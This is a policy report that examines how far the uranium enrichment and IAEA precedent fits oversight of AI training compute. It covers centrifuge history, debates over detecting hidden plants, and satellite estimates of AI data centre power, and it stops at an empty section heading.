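# Where the uranium enrichment precedent breaks down for AI compute oversight

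## Enriching uranium and training an AI model: the comparison and who makes it

Uranium enrichment turns natural uranium into fuel for power reactors or, taken further, into the explosive material of a nuclear weapon. It requires many specialised machines, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is responsible for checking that countries use them for peaceful purposes. Training a leading AI model also requires thousands of specialised processors, usually gathered in data centres that use a lot of power. People who want governments to oversee AI through this hardware, an approach researchers call compute governance, often cite enrichment as the precedent. Whether the precedent holds depends on how visible the facilities are from outside, whether some fixed quantity marks the danger, what a country can stockpile, what spreads once someone has made it, and what inspectors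 can count or find.

### Separating isotopes

Uranium has several isotopes, which share the same chemistry but differ in weight. Nearly all natural uranium is uranium-238, and about 0.72% is the lighter uranium-235. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a bomb, this chain reaction must spread through the material before the explosion blows it apart, and uranium-238 absorbs or slows too many neutrons for that. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Typical reactor fuel contains about 3.5%, uranium with 20% or more counts as highly enriched (HEU), and weapons typically use about 90%. A state can also make a bomb from plutonium, which it produces in a reactor. According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), producing the fissile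 material is the hardest step on either route.

Because the isotopes are chemically identical, a plant has to sort them by weight. In a gas centrifuge, operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into a tube spinning at very high speed. The heavier molecules crowd slightly towards the wall, and a circulating flow carries the lighter fraction to one end and the heavier fraction to the other. Engineers express the small gain per machine as a separation factor, which is the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the product divided by the same ratio in the waste. Wood and colleagues give 1.2 to 1.5 for centrifuges. Natural uranium has one atom of uranium-235 for roughly every 138 of uranium-238, while weapons-grade uranium has nine atoms of uranium-235 for every one of uranium-238, so a single pass falls far short of weapons grade.

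Plants therefore connect centrifuges in a cascade. Each stage sends its enriched gas to the next stage and its depleted gas back to the previous one. Adding stages in series raises the enrichment, and adding centrifuges in parallel increases the flow of material. Even first-generation centrifuges can enrich uranium to weapons grade in 30 to 40 stages. The older method, gaseous diffusion, pumps the gas through porous barriers and has a separation factor of at most 1.004, which is one reason its plants were much larger and easier to spot.

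The industry measures the effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant takes in a mass F of feed and splits it into a mass P of product and a mass W of waste, and let x_F, x_P and x_W be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. The separative work is

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

where V is a value function that the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

V is zero for an even mixture and grows as the material approaches all one isotope or all the other. Separative work is the value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what went in. Because V has no units, separative work is measured in kilograms. It does not measure energy, since two plants can use very different amounts of electricity to do the same separative work. A plant's capacity is the separative work it can do in a year.

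Measuring enrichment in SWU rather than percentages shows that most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done by the time it reaches reactor grade. Making 1 kg of 90% uranium from natural feed, with waste at 0.3%, takes about 214 kg of feed and about 192 SWU. A kilogram of 3.5% reactor fuel takes under 8 kg of feed and only about 4.3 SWU. But a plant making the weapons-grade kilogram from reactor fuel would need about 32 kg of fuel (if the waste from that step is at the natural concentration), and producing that fuel takes about 138 of the 192 SWU. Enriching it from 3.5% to 90% takes little more than a quarter of the total work. Wood and colleagues accordingly estimate that a state could produce weapons material about three times faster from low-enriched uranium than from natural uranium.

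The same machines can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for weapons. By one estimate, a plant that fuels one commercial reactor has enough capacity to make highly enriched uranium (HEU) for dozens of weapons a year. IAEA safeguards are the declarations, measurements and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They cannot physically stop a government from switching to weapons production, but are meant to detect the switch early enough for other governments to act.

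### Training a model

The basic machine for AI is the AI chip, a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models use. Many AI chips are data-centre versions of the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first built to render images. Developers link thousands of chips into a cluster, usually within one data centre, because communicating over longer distances makes the cluster less efficient.

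A model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that are close to random before training. During training, the chips run a batch of data through the model, measure how far the output is from the target, and adjust the weights to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. The trained weights fit in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model, modify it by further training, or copy it. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model "open-weight".

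Researchers measure the work of training a model in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the total depends on the number of weights, the volume of data, how often the developer reuses the data, and the training algorithm. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By that rule, a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP. "Compute" can mean either this total or the capacity of the chips to deliver it, a distinction similar to the one between the separative work done and a plant's separative capacity.

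Running a finished model is called inference. The same model needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token of output, a tiny fraction of the operations used to train it, though the total across many users and copies can be very large. A person or company without the means to train a frontier model may therefore still be able to run one.

### The comparison and its two readings

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, start with hardware because the other ingredients of AI are harder to govern. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can share without giving it up. Chips are physical objects that suppliers can refuse to sell to a buyer. Officials can detect large clusters and measure computing power, and a few companies dominate key steps of chip production.

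An appendix to their paper compares the two production chains. Miners dig uranium ore, mills process it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into low or highly enriched uranium. For AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Every step in both chains is long, difficult, expensive and potentially open to monitoring, and the products of both have safe and harmful uses.

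Much of the comparison's appeal comes from how few states have acquired nuclear weapons. US policymakers in the 1960s expected the weapons to spread quickly, and President Kennedy spoke of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed nations by the 1970s. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts ten states that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. Sastry and colleagues partly credit careful accounting of who makes nuclear material, where it goes and how people use it, backed by inspections, export controls, remote monitoring and serial numbers. They suggest that governments could likewise track AI chips from the factory to the data centre. They think chips may be the easier case in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers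 Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Those who make the comparison also acknowledge its limits. Chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them as they can nuclear material, and inspectors have no equivalent of the radiation measurements that reveal a nuclear sample's exact composition. The nuclear regime took decades and several crises to build, remains contested, and did not stop North Korea. Enriched uranium has a narrower set of uses than a highly capable model. The concession with the widest consequences is that someone who downloads a model's released weights skips the expensive step of training it, whereas knowing how a nuclear weapon works has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material.

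In the main diagram by Sastry and colleagues, chips take the place of uranium as the scarce input to the next process. In an appendix footnote, they call this analogy inexact. Uranium passes through an enrichment plant and comes out changed, whereas a chip stays in place, processes data, and can start another training run the next day. They therefore suggest comparing a single chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. They do not name a counterpart to enriched uranium in the footnote, but since training produces a model, the counterpart is the model's weights.

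| Enrichment | Chips as uranium | Chips as centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Material going in | Chips | Data |
| Machine | No clear counterpart | Chip |
| Plant | Data centre | Data centre |
| Effort | Training | Training, in FLOP |
| Product | Trained model | Weights |
| Main object of control | Chips, as a material to track | Chips as equipment, weights as product |

Whether chips are compared to uranium or to centrifuges affects the verdict on several points. If chips are the uranium, the controlled material comes in discrete, numbered units from a handful of factories, and a government that keeps track of them has gone a long way towards doing what the IAEA does. If chips are the centrifuges, the same government has an inventory of machines but still has to find out what they have made and who holds a copy. The centrifuge comparison fits the physical process better, so this report uses it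 from here on. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and a file of weights to enriched uranium. Arguments that depend on treating chips as uranium need to be considered separately, because much of the policy debate, including most of the appendix, relies on that comparison.

### Who invokes the precedent

Public figures who compare AI to nuclear technology usually want a similar oversight institution, and they seldom discuss centrifuges. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the best-known proposal in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which calls for "something like an IAEA" to cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The body would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They added that tracking compute and energy use could make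 the idea workable, and this part of the proposal draws specifically on the enrichment precedent. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI.

Altman has kept returning to the idea. At a summit in India in February 2026, he said that the world may need something like an IAEA to coordinate AI internationally (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), published after the summit, called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, but made no nuclear comparison. In July, an op-ed by Altman in the *Financial Times* proposed a US-led international forum and listed the IAEA as one of three models, alongside aviation safety rules and international financial standards. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*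 (2026) raised the difficulty that inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, whereas the data centres where developers train frontier models offer outsiders little to see.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has moved further from the comparison. Horowitz and Kahn, who criticise it, recount in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that when an interviewer asked Hassabis about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, he held up the IAEA as a guiding example. A year later, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which the US securities industry regulates itself under federal oversight. The essay does not mention the IAEA, and it defines a frontier model by its scores on capability tests, without reference to compute. According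 to Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the US aviation regulator as a model and wants a federal agency that can block a release. By the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading laboratories all wanted outside testing of frontier models, but only one still cited the IAEA in arguing for it.

### Who rejects it, and a reply

One of Horowitz and Kahn's three objections is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most consequential use of nuclear fission is still the bomb. AI has uses across the whole economy, most of them commercial, and even many of its military uses, such as decision support, are not weapons. Horowitz and Kahn accept that models might help unskilled people develop weapons of mass destruction, but they consider that danger uncertain and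 one factor among several. They point out that a larger supply of physics PhDs would also help people develop such weapons, yet nobody regulates advanced degrees as weapons.

Critics also object that AI has no input that a group of states can reliably withhold. Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and they describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel for those materials. Compute is the nearest equivalent, and they accept that its supply chain is very concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have moved advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale despite export controls, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms reduce how much compute a developer needs. Models are also software, which companies profit from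 distributing widely. If freely available models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states will have less reason to amass controlled chips. By comparing chips with fissile material, this argument assumes that chips are the counterpart of uranium.

Their remaining objection is that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude one transforms its position. They argue that AI is more like the combustion engine or electricity, where the advantage depends on how good the technology is and how well its owner uses it. They make an exception for superintelligence, which could introduce a similar threshold if it gave its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. They propose standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication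 Union as better models for AI governance.

Other critics reject less of the comparison. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, grant that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs, centrifuges in one case and advanced chips in the other, and that few actors have enough of them. But they object that civil and military uses are harder to separate in AI. In their account, a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, whereas no comparable threshold separates a peaceful model from a harmful one, and a system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear line is clear for the material but much less clear for the machines, because the same centrifuge plant can make either reactor fuel or HEU.

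Vermeer argues that the right governance model depends on how AI develops. A broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks of wide harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that authorities can monitor and control. The governance of genetic engineering may be a better guide for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain.

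*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them by the problem they address: the early governance of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Among the works on institutions, the idea of an "IAEA for AI" is heavily criticized, often by people who find parts of it useful. Critics cite the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software, the pace of AI development, the large role of private companies, and the lack of a shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima.

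Hatz replies that much of this literature does not need the two domains to be alike. Some researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe more exactly how AI competition differs from nuclear competition. Others cite the ambitious 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy so that equally ambitious plans for AI can be discussed. Many look for warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, in which the United States proposed in 1946 that an international authority take over dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance, and researchers infer that rivals will read a similar AI proposal the same way. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The sample favours Hatz's conclusion, since it includes only works that engage with a nuclear case or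 theory and make recommendations for AI, and people who think the comparison worthless rarely write those. Still, compute governance is an example of such a lesson, because researchers turned to chips after concluding that inspectors could not check software the way they check uranium.

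## From gaseous diffusion to centrifuges: how enrichment plants became hard to find

Proposals to oversee AI from outside its data centres rely on the assumption that serious work takes a large building and a lot of power. Uranium enrichment fitted that assumption for roughly the first twenty years of the nuclear age. Then engineers learned to build reliable gas centrifuges, and governments had to find other ways to look for enrichment plants.

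### The plant at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, using three methods. *Inside K-25* (Wellerstein, 2013) calls the gaseous-diffusion plant there, code-named K-25, the most expensive part of the Manhattan Project and supposedly the world's largest factory under one roof at the time. It was U-shaped, a mile long, four storeys high and up to 400 feet wide. According to the Nuclear Museum, it covered 44 acres (about 18 hectares) and cost $512 million, or $6.5 billion in 2010 dollars.

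Running the plant took a workforce and a power supply on the same scale. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and a co-author of Wood and colleagues, writes in a 2014 article that K-25 employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit (quoted by the blogger Milan in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). Planners chose Tennessee partly because the government-run Tennessee Valley Authority could supply that much power, according to the research institute IEER (2005). A foreign government with aerial photographs, or even the Authority's sales figures, would have had plenty of clues to the plant's existence.

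Diffusion needs a plant this big because each stage achieves so little. Gas molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through a barrier slightly more often, hence the separation factor of at most 1.004. Going from natural uranium to weapons grade means multiplying the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by about 1,240. If every stage multiplied the ratio by the full factor, the number of stages n would have to satisfy

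1.004^n = 1,240

which makes n nearly 1,800. A real plant needs more, because the factor compares a stage's product with its waste, and the gain over the material that entered the stage is only about half as large. Centrifuges, with their much larger separation factor, need only 30 to 40 stages.

Every diffusion stage also needs compressors to push the gas through the barrier, and nearly all the electricity that drives them ends up as heat. The long chain of stages sets a minimum size for the plant, since even a government that wanted material for only one bomb a year would have to build the whole chain.

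### What an observer can still measure

Wood and colleagues estimate that a diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square metre and a typical centrifuge plant about 160, similar to an average food-service building. At that level a centrifuge plant does not stand out in infrared images, and from the outside it can look like any other industrial building. The remaining sign is uranium gas escaping into the air, but very little gets out because most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, and nobody can detect it more than a few kilometres away. Air sampling might therefore confirm a suspicion about a particular site, but it would not work for searching a whole country.

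In the lecture slides *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (2014), Boyer, an engineer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that, as a rough rule, a centrifuge plant uses a fiftieth as much electricity as a diffusion plant. This ratio compares total consumption, whereas Wood and colleagues give consumption per square metre of plant. The two sources still agree fairly well, since the per-square-metre figure for diffusion (10,000) is about 60 times the one for centrifuges (160).

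In the passage that Milan quotes, Kemp says that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. Comparing this plant with K-25 exaggerates the difference between the two methods, because K-25 served the whole American bomb programme and Kemp's plant would serve a minimal one. But nobody could have shrunk a diffusion plant to that size, whereas a centrifuge plant can be built as small as its owner needs, and a small one can be enough for a first bomb.

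Around 1960, engineers at Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that a small secret centrifuge plant able to supply a few weapons "would not be too difficult to build", although its builders would have to solve complex technical problems. The declassified study appears in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). The US government responded by trying to keep the technology secret. According to Burr (2015), Secretary of State Christian Herter was at the forefront of an effort to get allies to classify the centrifuge. The negotiations leaked and helped inspire a front-page story in the *New York Times*. Abdul Qadeer Khan still managed to copy centrifuge designs in the Netherlands in the 1970s.

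Even then, inspectors had no good way to detect hidden centrifuge plants. According to Wood and colleagues, this gap went largely unnoticed for years because the only states with centrifuges already had nuclear weapons or were close allies of states that did.

### Kemp's case against relying on technology controls

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, the article Milan quotes, Kemp (2014) argues that controls on technology can no longer keep states from enriching uranium. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and a state that wants a weapon still needs nothing more advanced. Since then, information has spread and manufacturing tools have become better and easier to get. Kemp reasons that ordinary states were bound to become able to build such a machine at some point, without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the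 barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

The evidence is a history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Kemp and his collaborators also interviewed technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, and Kemp drew on formerly secret American and British government studies. Jenkins, a former British diplomat who reviewed the article, reports that thirteen of the twenty states built enrichment facilities without outside help, and that several of the others could have done so. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives a figure of fourteen, but for countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

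If most of these states did not depend on imports, refusing to sell to them would not have stopped them. Kemp therefore concludes that existing non-proliferation policies would have failed against the programmes in the sample. A small plant is also so hard to detect that governments cannot count on catching such a programme from outside. The history supports Kemp's conclusion about past programmes well, but it gives weaker support to the claim that nearly all states could succeed alone today, because some of the countries that did so, such as Italy and Sweden, had strong industries and well-run research institutions.

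Kemp would keep technology controls because they force a state to develop its own centrifuges and spend time on problems that a supplier could have solved. They also make high-performance centrifuges harder to obtain and still constrain other routes to a bomb. Controls can add to the difficulties of a state that struggles to run a research programme at all, as Libya did and Iraq may have, but Kemp expects only a small subset of future cases to be of this kind.

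Kemp focuses on motives because most of the states that mastered the centrifuge never built a weapon. In the MIT News interview, he suggests that having the option was enough for them. Many had close economic and security ties with the United States that a bomb would have put at risk, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 (NPT) had made restraint a mark of responsible conduct. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, describes a similar pattern over five decades, in which states able to produce fissile material usually delayed or gave up the weapons option. Kemp therefore wants governments to reduce the security threats that make a bomb attractive, and to make leaders expect vilification rather than prestige for seeking one. He admits that this would take time and require the United States to reconsider how useful its own arsenal is. States with few foreign ties, or with reason to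 fear for their existence, would be the hardest to persuade.

Kemp leaves the question of why states hold back to other researchers, so his case for working on motives rests mostly on the weakness of the alternative. Jenkins offers a partial explanation by crediting the NPT, whose members, in his view, see a shared benefit in avoiding an arms race with their neighbours. He counts nine states that did secret nuclear work after joining, or were suspected of it, and says that all but Iraq and Syria chose or agreed to stop well short of a weapon. This seems to leave out North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

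Jenkins also asked whether, if limits on technology are only a hurdle, the Western governments negotiating with Iran in 2014 should really insist on a dramatic cut in the number of centrifuges it was operating. Kemp's evidence does not settle that, because it concerns whether a state can acquire centrifuges. A state that already has them in a declared plant can produce weapons material faster if it has more of them.

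### Slow and failed programmes

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, published two years before Kemp's article, Hymans found that newer bomb projects had taken longer and succeeded less often than older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if building a bomb had become so much easier. He looked at 17 cases in which a government decided to pursue a bomb. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and they took about 17 years on average.

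Hymans blames management. He argues that it is harder to get large numbers of scientists and technicians to work with enough care and enthusiasm than to get the centrifuges to spin, and that leaders of states with weak institutions tend to interfere in ways that ruin the work. After India's nuclear test in 1974, President Tito of Yugoslavia ordered his generals to produce a bomb, but they never did. Mao's China succeeded within about five years under Nie Rongzhen, a gifted organiser who had the freedom to run the project properly. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), reviewing the book, accepted that these stories illustrate the value of good management, but noted that Hymans had set out to demonstrate something far more ambitious, a general theory of how efficient nuclear weapons projects are.

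The later average is based on only three projects, which took 5 years in South Africa, 18 in Pakistan and 29 in North Korea. Hymans himself warns that every list of past weapons projects is unreliable. He measures the time from the decision to build a bomb to the first successful test or usable weapon, by any route, so his averages provide little evidence of how long a centrifuge takes to develop. He also leaves out capable states that chose not to build a bomb, so the poor results since 1970 may partly reflect which governments were still trying.

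Despite their different figures, Kemp and Hymans both think politics now matters more than access to equipment, and Kemp grants that a badly run state may fail. They disagree about how common such states are among those that want a bomb. If Hymans is right, a state seeking a bomb may need decades to build one, which gives other governments more time to discover the project and respond. However, a slow programme can also stay secret for a long time.

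Montgomery goes further in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* and calls the spread of centrifuges a non-proliferation success on balance. Blueprints and parts rarely come with tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned by doing that cannot be written down. A buyer may not know why the designer chose a certain material, and may lack the factories the design requires. Imported designs can therefore slow a programme, and the purchases alert foreign intelligence services. Montgomery also agrees with Kemp about restraint, attributing the early end of programmes in countries such as Sweden, Switzerland and Australia largely to a lack of motive.

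Pakistan, working from stolen plans, needed six years to complete its centrifuge design, while programmes that developed a simpler machine at home needed two years on average. Montgomery takes these estimates, which are Kemp's, as evidence that imported technology can hold a country back. They also support Kemp's view that a competent state loses little when foreign suppliers refuse to sell to it. Montgomery's warning signs come mostly from states that looked to foreign suppliers. A state that makes its own parts produces far fewer of these signs, and North Korea was probably making its own by 2009.

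### Finding plants without the signature

When enrichment moved to centrifuges, governments lost the chance of finding an unknown plant from a distance by its size, power use or heat. They now depend on people, records and access to sites. A state that chose plutonium would still need a reactor, which is much easier to see.

Informants mattered most in exposing Iran's enrichment programme, the best-known case. It had been running in secret for more than 15 years when non-government sources revealed it in August 2002, and Iran confirmed the following February that it was building two centrifuge plants. In North Korea's case, Wood and colleagues could cite traces of highly enriched uranium in July 2008, reportedly found on North Korean documents, but no evidence of a plant had emerged. Outsiders got proof in 2010, when the North Koreans showed a plant to Siegfried Hecker, a former director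 of Los Alamos. *Gas Centrifuge Technology* (Boyer, 2014) lists that visit as the moment the plant was revealed.

Purchasing records had already shown North Korea ordering aluminium tubes whose dimensions suggested centrifuges. Montgomery thinks governments could have constrained the programme if they had handled this intelligence better. A UN resolution requires all states to control exports of sensitive components and criminalise private trafficking, although poorer states struggle to comply. Purchasing records are most useful before a state has learned to make its own components.

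A centrifuge plant still needs as much uranium as a diffusion plant to make the same product from the same feed, if both leave the same share of uranium-235 in their waste. A secret plant therefore needs a large secret supply, which its owner must either divert from declared stocks or obtain elsewhere. Boyer describes how inspectors monitor the declared stocks. They weigh and measure the cylinders of uranium that enter and leave a plant, audit the operator's records and check the whole inventory once a year. They can also ask to enter the centrifuge halls without warning. At smaller plants they do this 4 to 12 times a year, and the operator must let them in within two hours. Swipe samples from surfaces can reveal highly enriched uranium where the operator has declared none.

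All of this works best at sites the inspectors already know. At a declared plant, their main difficulty is acting quickly enough, because an operator can start turning reactor-grade uranium into weapons material within days. Elsewhere, they need a lead before they can use most of their tools, as Iraq's hidden programme showed before the 1991 Gulf War. Whether the IAEA had found all of Iran's facilities was an open question in Boyer's 2014 slides, and inspectors still do not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan.

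### A step that could happen only once

Enrichment plants became hard to find because centrifuges, first proposed decades earlier, finally worked. Physicists knew about both gaseous diffusion and centrifuges before anyone had built an enrichment plant. Frederick Lindemann and Francis Aston suggested separating isotopes by centrifuge in 1919, and Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia first did it in 1934, with chlorine. The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges too, but its engineers could not make them mechanically reliable. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, helped solve that problem after 1945 and later repeated the work in Virginia.

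A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes as much separative work by centrifuge as by diffusion, given the same feed and waste. The fall in power use came from the change in machine, not from better bomb designs or more skilled operators, and most of it happened at once.

Modern centrifuges do far more separative work than the early models, but these improvements do little to make enrichment plants harder to detect. The first generation was already good enough for a weapon, and a building that draws no more power than a canteen does not become much harder to spot if it draws half as much. Lasers might one day separate isotopes more cheaply still, and Boyer names them as a possible future source of proliferation. They could make enrichment easier for more states, but they could not make plants much harder to find by their heat, because centrifuge plants already give off no more heat than an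 ordinary building.

The centrifuge is also the cheapest way to make reactor fuel, so states could have kept enrichment plants easy to find only by asking the whole industry to stay with a more expensive process. In 2008 only two diffusion plants were still running, in the United States and France, and both have since closed. Wood and colleagues estimate that even a national centrifuge plant that enriched uranium at three times the market price would add less than 10% to the cost of nuclear power. A government can therefore defend such a plant as insurance against losing its foreign supply.

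An equally abrupt change in AI would require a new training method that cut a data centre's power needs by a factor of about 50. Better chips and algorithms bring smaller gains each year, which developers can use for larger training runs as well as for smaller facilities.

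## The largest AI data centres: are their signatures growing or shrinking?

Leading AI companies have used improved chips and algorithms to train better models in larger data centres, so the biggest sites need more power every year. Meanwhile, the power needed to reach any given level of capability keeps falling. People who compare AI with centrifuges often conflate these trends, although the first makes AI development easier to monitor from outside and the second makes it harder.

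### Colossus 2 from above

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026. *Colossus 2*, a profile of the site by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that it could supply 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power, which is the power available to computing equipment. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The owner, SpaceXAI, shares the site with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes a coding tool. The site cost about $36 billion, and its chips have the computing capacity of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

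Epoch AI followed the construction through satellite and drone images. In February 2025 builders were clearing land next to an existing building. By September they had installed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW. Several gas turbines stood just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. The energy tracker Cleanview reports that transmission lines carry power from the turbines to the data centre. More cooling equipment and turbines followed, and by June 2026 a third building had half a roof.

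Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most informative because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate the capacity of each from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate

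IT power = number of units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. If they know how many chips a site has, they can use a more reliable formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

The 946 MW estimate for Colossus 2 comes from the second method. In a filing with US securities regulators, SpaceX had reported three groups of chips drawing about 210, about 220 and at least 400 MW. These add up to 830 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 gives 946. Epoch AI also calculated about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the turbines. The precise figure therefore depends on the owner's disclosure, but an observer without the filing would have come within about 10% of it. Images can also contradict an owner's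 claim. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images from an earlier stage showed only 350 MW of cooling at the site, which was claimed to have a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of capacity.

At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Estimates for other sites are usually less exact. Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one type of cooling for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an implausible figure for a building of that size.

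### What the images miss

Measuring a known site is easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, a news report or an existing database. For example, it learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Mississippi. Knowing the county, its analysts looked for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Permits often supply an address or a generator count, but local governments differ in what they publish. Companies mostly advertise these projects, and the United States has many public records. Even so, Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

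Much of the rest may be at smaller sites, because those below about 100 MW are harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller data centres may occupy existing buildings or city blocks and lack a clear signature. Some large ones are also hard to identify. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

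Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips in a building, their type or their power use. Epoch AI's results suggest they were too pessimistic about power, at least where the cooling equipment is outdoors. Their argument is stronger for chips, because Epoch AI often has to infer the type from who owns the site and when it opened. Images also cannot show what the chips are doing.

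A data centre may serve many users and run many jobs at once. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch AI's model database to estimate that the largest known training run draws just over 100 MW. Colossus 2, at 946 MW, could supply nine such runs. Its signature is therefore that of a site where a company might train a leading model, and it overstates the power one run needs.

### Bigger sites every year

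Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months, a 2.3-fold increase each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, a 3.3-fold increase each year, in Epoch AI's data. Computing capacity grew faster because newer chips do more work per unit of energy. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 gives an energy efficiency improvement of about 1.4-fold a year, the same as Epoch AI's separate estimate for leading chips.

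The largest AI data centre by power capacity can change within weeks. By early November 2026, an Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had reached 1,037 MW and overtaken Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The same listing has Colossus 2 back in first place by the end of the month, with 1,246 MW. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin may reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

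Training runs are growing as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used for the largest runs is growing about fivefold a year. Poleg estimates that the power needed for a frontier run has risen about twentyfold since OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020. As long as these trends hold, a government looking for the most advanced training runs will have larger signatures to detect each year.

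### The same capability with less compute

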